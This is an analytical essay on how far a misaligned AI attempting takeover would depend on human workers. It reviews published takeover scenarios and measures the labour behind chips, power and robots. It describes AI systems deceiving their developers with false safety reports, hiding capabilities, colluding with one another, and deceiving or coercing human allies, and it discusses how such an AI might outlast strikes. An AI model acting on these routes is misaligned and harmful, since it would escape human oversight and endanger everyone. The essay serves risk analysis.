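In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, x_h is the share of all resources people need to be as well off as before. It equals 1/s, where s is how many times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. If s is 10, an invented value, x_h is a tenth. As long as x̄ is no larger than that, a deal that benefits both sides exists until the AI can maintain 90% of its full productivity without people. This condition does not include the AI's overall capability, so a brilliant AI that nobody will repair depends on people as much as a mediocre one in the same position.

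Even if such a deal exists, people might not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people that could be less than they had before AI. In Mohseni's illustrative calculation, people fall below their old standard before the AI reaches the limit of independence, because its bargaining power also grows.

People could still have leverage over a fully independent AI if they could damage it. Mohseni finds that a deal could then keep them above their old standard only if they could destroy more than a certain fraction of the AI's potential output (x_h, which is one tenth in the example). Sabotage therefore gives people enough leverage only if the damage they could do grows with the AI's productive capacity.

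### The last workers

Mohseni's model mostly treats humanity as a single party, but an AI would need particular people for particular jobs, and their number would change as machines improved. Suppose the AI needs 100 million workers to keep itself and its machines running, somewhat above Cotra's guess of tens of millions for today's AI. Suppose it also needs one guard for every ten workers and can spend $100 billion a year on rewards. All the figures in this table are invented.

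| Work automated | Workers still needed | Guards needed | Reward per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million | 10 million | $1,000 |
| 90% | 10 million | 1 million | $10,000 |
| 99% | 1 million | 100,000 | $100,000 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 10,000 | $1 million |

At 90% automation, the AI still needs as many people as live in a medium-sized country. At 99.9%, it needs only as many as live in a city. It can make each of them rich or keep them all under guard, so it no longer matters if everyone else refuses to cooperate.

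But the last workers could also be very powerful. If all production stops without them, each of the 100,000 supports a thousand times as much output as each of the original 100 million did. They might also organise more easily than 100 million people could. If the AI can instead skip their tasks and lose only 0.1% of its output, even a strike by all of them would achieve almost nothing.

Workers' power over the AI also depends on how soon a strike would harm it. A data centre may have to shut down within minutes if its cooling pumps fail, so the people who repair them could do harm quickly by refusing to work. If the engineers who install machines in chip factories stopped work, existing chips could keep running for years. The AI could use that time to train replacements or build better robots, and it could gain more time by stockpiling chips and spare parts. To succeed, a strike would have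 to last longer than the stocks and longer than it takes the AI to find substitutes.

In selectorate theory's terms, the workers the AI needs are the winning coalition (W), and everyone able and willing to do the job is the selectorate (S). If 100,000 people repair pumps and ten million could learn to do it in a month, the AI can replace anyone who refuses. If it needs 100,000 chip engineers and only 110,000 people in the world have the skill, it can lose no more than 10,000 of them. Workers would have the most bargaining power if their jobs were both as urgent as pump repair and as hard to learn as chip engineering.

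Relying on coercion weakens even a strong ruler. An AI could threaten the families of 100,000 people far more easily than those of 100 million. Skilled work is harder to force than simple labour, because a guard can see whether a man is carrying sacks but may not notice that an engineer is calibrating a machine badly. An AI that understood the machine might notice, but it would still need guards, and if they were human it would depend on their loyalty, as Hume's sultan did.

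The last workers would also have reason to act early. Mohseni draws on a standard idea in the theory of war, that a side growing in power cannot credibly promise to honour today's bargain once it is stronger. An AI could offer its engineers a million dollars a year for life, but it would not need to keep paying once robots could do their jobs. The engineers would therefore do best to strike while the AI still needed them, which would give the AI reason to hide how close it was to replacing them.

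### Conquerors who want the people

When Patel interviewed Shulman, he raised an argument he thought Shulman had made, that conquerors refrain from killing whole populations because much of a region's value lies in its people, but that an AI might not have this reason for restraint. Shulman answered, "That depends."

He first suggested that AI factions that could not coordinate might avoid fighting each other for the same reason a lion might avoid fighting a rival for its territory, which is that it would risk death to remove one competitor among many. But he thought the threat of mutual destruction might deter a misaligned AI less than it deters a human government. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of AI systems, so an AI may care little whether a particular copy survives. If some copies survived a war, along with enough equipment to rebuild industry, the deaths of all human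 workers would only delay its plans. He added that with current technology, that equipment would have to be very large.

The argument that what a conqueror gains is mainly people is only partly true of human conquerors. Germany valued French workers for their output, but in eastern Europe it wanted land, and the SS planners of the *Generalplan Ost* intended to remove tens of millions of people to make room for German settlers.

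An AI's goals would matter more once it no longer needed human workers. Until then, almost any goal would give it a reason to keep useful workers alive, though not necessarily anyone else. After that, an AI whose goal was to receive human approval would still need people, though it might prefer captives who always approved. One with a modest goal that it had already achieved might ignore people. Mohseni cites an argument by Barnett (2024) that an AI that does not need people also has less reason to harm them. This is plausible as long as people cannot threaten it, for example by building a rival AI.

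An AI that always wanted more resources would be more dangerous, because people use land and energy that it could put to other uses. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. But he makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, since it could then be profitable to starve people to make more AI. In Mohseni's model, people stay as well off as before only if an AI with insatiable goals cares about them almost perfectly. Even an AI that wanted to keep people might not leave them free. Mohseni points to domestication as a lasting partnership between unequal species, in which one side gains considerable control over the other's reproduction.

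### A reversed shortage

The hypothesis of a reversed shortage is that administrators would be the first people an AI could do without, while it would need enforcers and producers for longer. In western Europe, Germany relied most on local administrators because it had an army but too few clerks who knew the country. An AI might have as many clerks as its chips could run, but no one to enforce its orders in person.

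If this is right, resistance that would have hindered the Germans could fail against an AI. A Dutch registrar who burned the card catalogue in 1941 would have destroyed information the Germans could not easily replace. An AI might rebuild the list from phone records and bank payments. But an electrician who refused to reconnect a substation could harm an AI more than he would have harmed the Germans, who had army engineers.

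The hypothesis could be wrong in several ways. Offices may still need people because the public will not accept orders from a machine, or because the records contain errors that only a local clerk would notice. Robots may improve fast enough to end the shortage of bodies quickly. An AI might also overcome the shortage by using its surplus of clerks to find, hire and supervise large numbers of human workers, many of whom would not know whom they worked for.

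## Human help assumed in published takeover scenarios

Anyone who describes an AI takeover step by step has to decide who does the physical work. Five accounts published between 2022 and 2025 differ on this.

Holden Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) on his blog, Cold Takes, while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the safety researcher Paul Christiano described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. Patel interviewed Carl Shulman the same year. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is an imagined history of an American company called OpenBrain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI named Sable.

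The older accounts and *AI 2027* are partly out of date, but the work they assign to people depends less on the timing. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Christiano said in February 2023 that people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system then running had turned on them at once. According to a November 2025 note, 2027 was the *AI 2027* authors' single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

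| Scenario | Phase | Human help | Knowing or unwitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, if the AI waits | Concealed | Firms and governments build chips, factories, robots and automated armies | Unwitting |
| Shulman, if the AI moves early | Seizure, dependent | Governments provide sites and workers, and human factions fight | Mostly knowing, with some unwitting hired help |
| Karnofsky | Concealed | Allies rent servers and property, and other people build robots | Both |
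| Karnofsky | Seizure | Political leaders and company heads give in to threats, and a government may protect the AI's sites | Knowing |
| Christiano | Concealed | People put AI in charge of factories, infrastructure and law enforcement | Unwitting |
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Concealed | Officials give the AI authority, and workers build its factories | Unwitting |
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Seizure | None | – |
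| Yudkowsky and Soares | Concealed | The developer's staff train the AI and make a smaller model from it | Unwitting |

A scenario can show that each step in an account leaves the AI with what it needs for the next, but not that the steps are likely. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that every detail is another opportunity for their story to be wrong. They set it in the near future because that was easier to write. They argue that Sable has many options, and that almost every path leads to the same outcome even if this one fails. If so, a takeover could be likely even though each route is unlikely, because the chances of separate routes add up. But one story cannot establish that the other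 routes exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case has to rest on the arguments in the first part of their book.

Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these writers influenced one another. Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussing his essay and cites an earlier scenario by Christiano. Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, had previously worked through takeover stories on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with help from Daniel Kokotajlo. The assumption, made by several of them, that people will build the robots is therefore closer to a shared opinion among colleagues than to several independent findings.

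### If the AI waits

Shulman describes different scenarios depending on when the AI acts. In the one he treats as central, AI systems have secretly gained control of the computers that people use to train and monitor them. Their developers receive only good reports, so people believe they have solved the safety problem and keep building.

People build the robots because companies want more output and governments fear falling behind. Shulman told Patel that a country one or two years ahead of its rivals could delay building robot armies, but that it might take the risk once the others drew close. Even if no government built such an army, a large robot industry would give the AI much of the same power, because AI would be running it anyway. By the time the AI acted openly, it would need hardly any human help, because people would already have done an enormous amount of work for it without knowing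 they had a reason to refuse.

Christiano's scenario reaches much the same position without starting from a plot. People have already put AI in charge of warehouses, factories and data centres, along with most programming and financial trading. AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. As the world becomes harder to follow, people increasingly choose systems by their results, because nobody has time to check how the systems reach their decisions.

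Christiano expects AI to become able to take over even in the futures he is optimistic about. In those futures, people wait to let AI become that capable until they have good reason to think it wouldn't try. People therefore give AI the same help whether or not a takeover follows, which makes that help very hard to withhold. A warehouse manager who wanted to avoid helping an AI take over would have to refuse useful automation in general. The process resembles the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that it can end in a deliberate seizure of power.

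Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the human work in more detail. In early 2027 OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves carrying out long tasks, and uses the recordings as training data. That autumn its safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's aims instead of the company's.

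Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials and convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons. Commanders agree to take people out of military decisions. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the economy and most regulations do not apply. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries and a share of the profits. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, giving instructions as detailed as how to build a factory.

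By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 people realise they are obsolete, though managers still go through the motions of managing and a few niche industries still sell to the robot economy. In 2030 the AI kills everyone.

The workers in the zones know that an AI gives them orders but not that it is pursuing its own ends, so their cooperation is still unwitting. The Dutch clerks who registered Jews in 1941 were in nearly the opposite position, because they knew they worked for a hostile ruler but not what he would do with the cards. Robots replace the workers in less than two years, whereas Lee thought an AI might be able to direct people this way a decade or more before robots could do the work.

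The AI becomes self-sufficient before it seizes power, so it never has to rule people whose labour it needs. By late 2027 it could plausibly have attempted a coup, but it holds back because people might still be able to switch it off. Workers are probably most able to obstruct it in 2028, when it needs them to build its factories, but that is also when they have the least reason to try.

In the Sable story, some of the help comes from engineers at the developer, Galvanic, who advance Sable's plans by doing their normal jobs. Like other AI companies, Galvanic uses its large model to produce a smaller, cheaper one, a process called distillation. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video retelling of the book, Sable makes sure that this work produces exactly the small model it wants. It also holds back a proof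 of a famous mathematical conjecture, because solving it would attract attention.

### If the AI moves early

An AI that acted before enough robots existed would have to pay, persuade or threaten people. Shulman suggested that it could use stolen money to hire some of them under false pretences. Patel objected that banking requires paperwork and people appearing in person. Shulman answered that this was only a way to begin, and that nobody could build a national army with a few tens of billions of stolen dollars.

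For anything larger, the AI would need the help of states. Shulman imagined it offering advanced technology to governments that have fallen behind, in return for land, workers and protection. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that the AI could argue that it was not hostile, had never chosen the officials who controlled it, and would give up little by treating its partners well. A government that refused would also have to worry that a rival had accepted. The AI could combine these offers with threats against whole countries or individual leaders.

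Alexander gives the historical version of this argument on Astral Codex Ten. Native leaders understood that Europeans threatened their independence but often invited them into local wars anyway. One side might offer the British a foothold in exchange for military aid, and the other side then had to turn to the French to keep up. Both sides could see where this was leading but could not coordinate well enough to stop it. Alexander thinks the United States and China might similarly give AI important roles to keep up with each other. His example weakens Patel's objection because it shows that an alliance can seem sensible to each side once its rival has an ally, yet be disastrous for both.

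Shulman's main example is the conquest of Mexico in 1519–21. Better weapons let a few Spaniards win local battles, which made them an obvious centre for a coalition. People who resented Aztec rule but might not have risen alone could expect others to join the Spaniards too, so local allies did most of the fighting.

Those allies cooperated knowingly, though people can do so without wanting or even foreseeing the outcome. The Tlaxcalans, the best known of them, had fought the Aztecs for generations and saw a chance to defeat them. The Tlaxcalans knew whom they were helping, but not how much power the Spaniards would eventually have over them. Vichy's leaders similarly knew that they were dealing with Germany but misjudged how the war would end.

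The Spanish conquest of Mexico is an imperfect guide to what such alliances can achieve. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, so the coalition does not explain the whole victory. The Spaniards could also promise their allies a place in a society that would need human labour for a long time, and their ally Tlaxcala kept some privileges under Spanish rule. An AI that expected to replace human labour would have less reason to keep such a promise.

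A misaligned AI might also need far fewer allies than the Spaniards did. Shulman recalled that American-led forces in the two Iraq wars inflicted about a hundred times the losses they suffered in the initial fighting, largely because their weapons hit their targets. If an AI could give its partners a comparable advantage, one well-equipped state might replace a large coalition. That state would still need its officials to govern, its soldiers to fight and its factories to supply them. The experience of Vichy suggests that many people would keep working if their own government had made the deal, particularly if they did not know it was with an AI.

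Karnofsky describes a smaller operation, run by AI systems that are no cleverer than people but much more numerous. He estimates how many there could be from the computing power needed to train the first human-level system, about 10³⁰ operations, and the power needed to run one copy, about 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

The computers that trained the system could therefore run roughly 300 million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs to this estimate are rough. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, the number would fall to 30 million, which would still be an enormous office workforce but could not do physical work by itself.

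In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies do the physical tasks that an AI without a body cannot. They rent servers and buy property, so the AI's headquarters officially belongs to people and gives the authorities little reason for suspicion. The AI might deceive some allies, blackmail others, and win some over with a sincere promise to treat them better once it was in charge. Other people could manufacture robots without knowing that the AI could take control of the machines. Karnofsky thinks that even if governments allowed only a few AI systems to run, one of them could start with a handful of allies whose activities looked like those of an ordinary investment firm.

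Karnofsky's scenario resembles the hypothesis of a reversed shortage, in which an AI can do plenty of clerical work but has too few workers for physical tasks. In his account, the AI solves this by recruiting people. He doesn't estimate how many it would need before its robots took over the work, so the number could be a few hundred or the population of a large country.

### Dependence on supply chains

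A published takeover scenario can go from an AI's plan to a finished robot in one sentence. Building that robot requires motors, magnets and chips, each of which depends on mines, refineries and specialised factories in several countries. Patel asked whether this dependence would make an AI easy to disrupt.

Shulman called the concentration of the chip industry "a little good", mainly because it gave governments a chance to regulate AI before a takeover attempt. He thought it would also constrain an AI that revealed itself early, while people could still attack its server farms. But if the AI stayed hidden, existing supply chains would deliver everything it needed to become independent of them.

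*AI 2027* partly accounts for supply chains. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the robot economy grows faster because it can trade with the human one, and that it has to find its own raw materials only when it is about as large. Miners and lorry drivers outside the zones must therefore be supplying it for much of 2028 and 2029. They never appear in the story because they do not know they are helping a takeover, only that they have a very good customer.

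The objection is therefore stronger against the pace of these scenarios than against their logic. In *AI 2027*, the machines nearly pass Cotra's test of self-sufficiency within about two years of the first zones, whereas Lee's median estimate is fifty years. If Lee is closer to the truth, an AI would have to either hide its aims for decades while people inspected, repaired and replaced the systems it ran on, or take over sooner and govern people whose work it still needed.

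### AI systems acting together

Karnofsky begins from the premise that AI systems everywhere coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and he leaves the reason for later essays. One objection is that companies and governments would have their own AI systems to keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that if the systems share an interest in defeating people, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of humans. This is true, but he is assuming that the systems would cooperate, which is the point in dispute.

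Christiano explains how the cooperation might arise. Each system's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, as it does for people considering a revolt. Misbehaving alone is a losing strategy because the other systems can stop it or alert people, but joining in becomes worthwhile if most of the others are about to do so. A war could change what the systems expect of each other by making it harder for humans to notice and correct problems. A few early defections could also persuade other systems that people were losing control, and they might then defect as well.

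There are reasons to think a conspiracy would be difficult. Shulman points out that AI systems in training are under constant pressure to produce whatever people rate most highly, and people would rate proof of a conspiracy very highly. He doesn't think any human plotters have faced this problem. Alexander discusses offering an amnesty, in which a misaligned AI that turned itself in would receive some of what it wanted. Kokotajlo's main worry was that people might not keep their side of the deal.

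Alexander and Kokotajlo also consider how AI systems might divide into factions. A few companies would each train a large model, and all the copies of one model might share its values, so the natural factions would be the models of different companies. *AI 2027* has two such factions, one American and one Chinese, which settle their differences by designing a joint successor that serves both.

An AI needs less human help if AI systems are united, as these scenarios assume. An AI with rivals could not rely on the other AIs that ran factories and armies, and those AIs might warn people about it. It would have more reason to seek human allies and offer them better terms. The rivalry could also tempt governments into the competing alliances that Alexander describes.

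### Whether people would go along

In *AI 2027*, ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington, an employee leaks the safety researchers' warning to the press, and foreign governments demand a pause. After the leak, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The opposition fails because a committee of ten decides whether to pause, and most of its members are more afraid of losing to China. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a "slowdown" ending, which starts from the same committee but leaves people in control.

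Kokotajlo and colleagues say they deliberately avoided assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. They think their plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Shulman likewise told Patel that propaganda was not all-powerful and that people resist persuasion a good deal.

In both accounts the AI has to win over a small number of leaders, while most other people do as they are told or work for the pay. Germany obtained French goods in much the same way, by bargaining with Vichy and paying the factories, without having to persuade the machinists. It is therefore reasonable to assume that people would comply during the concealed phase, when each person is doing an ordinary job for good pay.

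Human help becomes less secure once people know they are dealing with a misaligned AI. Patel mentioned the Taliban and the Viet Cong, who outlasted a far better-armed enemy. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but that moral, legal and reputational limits kept them from suppressing the insurgents. He expects an AI to lack those limits and to be able to watch everyone through phones and cameras. On this view, it would need hardly any human police or informers. This assumes much more than an AI that can do ordinary lobbying. Without this assumption, the rest of the early branch of his scenario is harder to defend, because an AI that could not suppress resistance would have to keep its human allies satisfied for longer.

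Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed stories. In their experience, the optimistic stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. A harder test for both sides would be a version of *AI 2027* in which people discover that Agent-5 is misaligned in mid-2028, when it has the military's trust but its factories still need human workers. A worker in one of the zones would have a large salary and no old job to go back to. He might walk out if he thought everyone else would, and Christiano attributes the same calculation to AI systems.

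## Measurements of the physical work AI still needs from people

Every AI system runs on chips that people install, power, cool, repair and eventually replace. An AI that took control would still need people for this work. How long it needed them would depend on how much of the work is urgent and how much of it robots can do.

### Who keeps the chips running

The approximate headcounts below come from the US Census Bureau, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the companies' own reports, the International Labour Organization and the shipping associations BIMCO and ICS. The last column is a rough judgement, because nobody has tested what happens when all this work stops.

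| Part of the chain | People | What they do | If they all stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 500,000 in the US industry that includes them (2023) | Replace failed servers, maintain cooling and power equipment | A fault could stop a site within hours; without one it might run for months |
| Electricity | 400,000 in US generation, transmission and distribution (2024) | Run power stations, balance the grid, repair lines | Power fails within hours to weeks |
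| Chip factories | More than 80,000 at TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips (2024) | Run and maintain production | Existing chips keep working, but no new ones arrive |
| Chip-making equipment | 120,000 at ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron (2024–25) | Build, install and service the machines in chip factories | Factories lose output over weeks or months |
| Mines | 21 million worldwide (2019) | Extract coal, copper, quartz and other minerals | Coal power fails within months; other users draw on stocks |
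| Transport | 2.2 million US heavy-lorry drivers (2024); 1.9 million seafarers worldwide (2021) | Move fuel, chemicals, parts and finished machines | Shortages begin within days or weeks |

Most of these people mainly serve customers other than AI companies. The Census Bureau's category includes people who host websites and process payrolls, and most miners extract materials that chips don't contain. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, so the data centres' proportional share of the electricity workforce would be about 18,000 people. But data centres need whole power stations and repair crews, which could not function with only 4.4% of their workers.

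If Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people is about right, nearly all of them work far from any data centre, in jobs such as mining copper or driving lorries. Few would think of themselves as working for AI.

### Running machines and replacing them

Without human workers, the electricity supply would probably fail before the chips did. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from minute to minute. Computers do much of this, but people handle the unusual cases. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had a few dozen control-room staff live at work because it could not easily have replaced them if they had caught Covid. Power stations also need fuel. Gas-fired stations burn it as it arrives by pipeline, coal stations often keep two or three months' supply, and nuclear reactors run for eighteen months to two years between refuellings.

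The developer Crusoe designed OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, as eight buildings that together draw 1.2 gigawatts and hold about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. More than 6,000 people were building it in the autumn of 2025. Published estimates of its permanent staff range from about a hundred to well over a thousand.

How many of them would it take just to replace broken chips? Meta published unusually detailed failure records in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times, and faults in their memory did so another 72 times. That gives

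failures per chip per year = (148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

At this rate the Abilene site would have about 36,000 failures a year, or 100 a day. If a technician could handle six per shift (an invented figure), about two dozen technicians each working five shifts a week could keep up.

If nobody replaced anything and the failure rate stayed the same, the share of chips still working after t years would be e^(−0.09t), or 96% after six months, 91% after a year and 64% after five years. The true share could be higher, because many chips that fail during training work again after a restart, or lower, because chips fail more often as they age and one broken pump or switch can disable hundreds of healthy ones. Still, most chips would probably last for years, so the urgent work for an AI would be maintaining the cooling and the power supply.

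Backup generators would not help for long. Running the whole Abilene site on diesel would take nearly 8 million litres a day, or about 260 road tankers. An AI that controlled the site but had lost the grid and the gas pipeline would need drivers, and their employers, to keep delivering fuel.

AI companies typically write chips off over five or six years, so a site this size needs perhaps 70,000 or 80,000 replacements a year to keep the same number. Each chip takes several months to pass through the factory. The most advanced chips also need lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, and only ASML makes the most advanced type. ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers, so its 44,000 employees are a small part of the workforce behind each machine. Some of the suppliers may be the only firms that can make a particular mirror or valve.

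To survive a year or two of open conflict, an AI would therefore need small workforces at its data centres and on the grids that power them, but to last for decades it would need workers along the entire supply chain, or robots that could replace them.

### What robots do now

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, defines an industrial robot as any programmable machine for handling objects that moves along at least three axes. Most are arms that stand in one place and weld, paint or move parts. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that a record 5 million were in use in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Outside the factory, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for moving goods, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport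 and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026).

A robot shaped roughly like a human could in principle take over a person's job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Such humanoid robots are still rare, and counts of them differ. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that IFR found about 7,000 sales in 2025 for industrial and professional service use. IFR counted robots that look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, with or without legs, and excluded consumer and military robots. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives the research firm Omdia's count of about 13,000 for the same year. Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* reports a still higher figure from IDC, another research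 firm.

Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's total as more than 22,000, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). One reason the totals differ is a dispute over whether to count machines with a human torso on a wheeled base. Unitree, which makes walking robots, objects to its rival Agibot counting them.

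What buyers do with the robots is more revealing than the totals. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown:

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Producing data and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

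Factories and warehouses thus took about 18%, or some 3,900 robots. This could easily be consistent with Smart Analytics Global's figure of more than 70% of shipments for "industrial and commercial applications", if that category includes shows and guiding. In Counterpoint's figures, those two uses, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3%.

American makers shipped far fewer humanoids than the Chinese leaders. Omdia estimates that Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025 (China Daily, 2026). An IFR official told Reuters in September 2026 that carmakers, among the first customers, were piloting single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant.

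The best-documented pilot was at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November 2025, the robot maker Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there, running for over 1,250 hours across about eleven months. That is about 72 parts an hour, in fewer hours than one full-time employee would work over the same period. The robots did the same task throughout, and their forearms failed more often than any other component. These results come from Figure itself, which had an obvious interest in reporting good ones.

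Independent tests are rarer and show weaker results. In 2025 Stanford researchers ran the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with fifty simulated household chores, and the winning entry earned about 26% of the available credit. Newer systems would probably do better, but the simulation also leaves out the slippery and breakable objects of a real kitchen. The engineer Benjie Holson proposed fifteen tests for robots that an eight-year-old can pass, including hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. The start-up Physical Intelligence said in December 2025 that its robots had managed several of Holson's tasks after extra training, but it had run the trials itself.

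Many of these machines depend on human work that the shipment figures don't count. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes how robots are usually taught a skill. A person steers the robot by remote control through a task lasting ten to thirty seconds, hundreds of times, and a neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with cameras while they fold T-shirts. The company 1X, which sells a household humanoid, offers to have an employee operate it remotely when it encounters a chore it doesn't know.

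If a misaligned AI could learn to control the robot itself, remote operators would be the easiest of these people to do without. It would be harder to do without the mechanic who replaces the robot's broken forearm.

### From coached workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how an AI-run economy might get past this point. It assumes that AI can already do all mental work cheaply and in great quantity, and predicts that physical production would then develop in three stages.

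In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. It designs the products, plans the factory and tells each worker what to do next. Forethought argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the manual work and build the factories that make more robots. Forethought estimates that such a system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as the technology improved. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble materials and perhaps copy themselves within days or weeks. For this stage, Forethought relies on comparisons with living things and on how costs have fallen as industries gained experience.

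The estimates for people directed by AI and for robot factories matter most here, and the tenfold gain from AI direction looks high. American industrial production somewhat more than doubled between 1939 and 1944, helped by unemployed workers, idle factories and the urgency of war. A superhuman planner might do much better than the War Production Board, but physical processes such as concrete setting would still take time, and Forethought has no example of a large economy growing tenfold in a few years. If the estimate is right, though, an AI that wanted only to maintain its existing machines could manage with perhaps a tenth of the workers, even before it had any good robots.

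In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, described how the change might begin. The world makes millions of cars a year, and he thinks robots need similar parts and materials. A rich company with superintelligent AI would therefore buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them. He expects a mixture of machines, including mining robots, self-driving vehicles, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids. At first, as in the scenario, the company would pay people, millions of them by his estimate, to work in special zones under the AI's direction. Such a worker, whom he calls a "moist robot", would not need to know anything about construction, because the AI would coach them by phone.

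Carmakers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and an ordinary car weighs as much as twenty humanoid robots. By weight, one per cent of that capacity would make about 18 million robots a year. This estimate is optimistic, because a humanoid needs dozens of compact motors and gears that a car does not have. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, relays Elon Musk's explanation that Tesla finds its Optimus robot so difficult because nearly all the components are new and have no supply chain yet. Musk runs both a car company and a robot programme, so his experience is direct evidence that conversion would not be easy. Carmakers' wartime move into aircraft production was also slower than people tend to remember. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and did not reach its target of a bomber an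 hour until 1944.

Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast a robot economy could ultimately grow is far more extreme. He argues that physics would allow it to grow as fast as grass, which doubles in a few weeks with sun and a little water, or algae, which double in hours. He presents this as an upper bound, and it doesn't help much in predicting how soon engineers, human or otherwise, could get near that speed, since grass copies itself without mines, chip factories or precision gears.

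### How a yearly doubling follows

The yearly doubling of robot factories has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates it from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the 2017 tables for 402 industries and assumes that machines replace all the workers while production methods stay the same. In a version with only one industry, the fastest possible growth rate would be

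g = (1 − a) / k

where a is the share of each year's output that production uses up, including the replacement of worn-out machines, and k is the value of the machines and buildings needed to produce one unit of output a year. Suppose a is 0.4 and k is 0.9, both invented. Then g is 67% a year, and the economy doubles in about a year. If each unit of output needed twice as much equipment, doubling would take about two years.

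The real economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because extra machines are of little use without extra workers. Robots would remove the need for those workers. Binder finds a doubling time of roughly one year, or well under two if he allows for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double in 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the doubling time.

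Binder also models how today's economy would get there if AI that could do all human mental work arrived now. Overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years. In the meantime, investors would compete for machines and construction workers, and more people might take factory jobs. Kokotajlo expects the same. The number of workers an AI needs could therefore rise before it falls, whereas in the simple model of shrinking need, automation reduces it from the start.

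### Hands, power and suppliers

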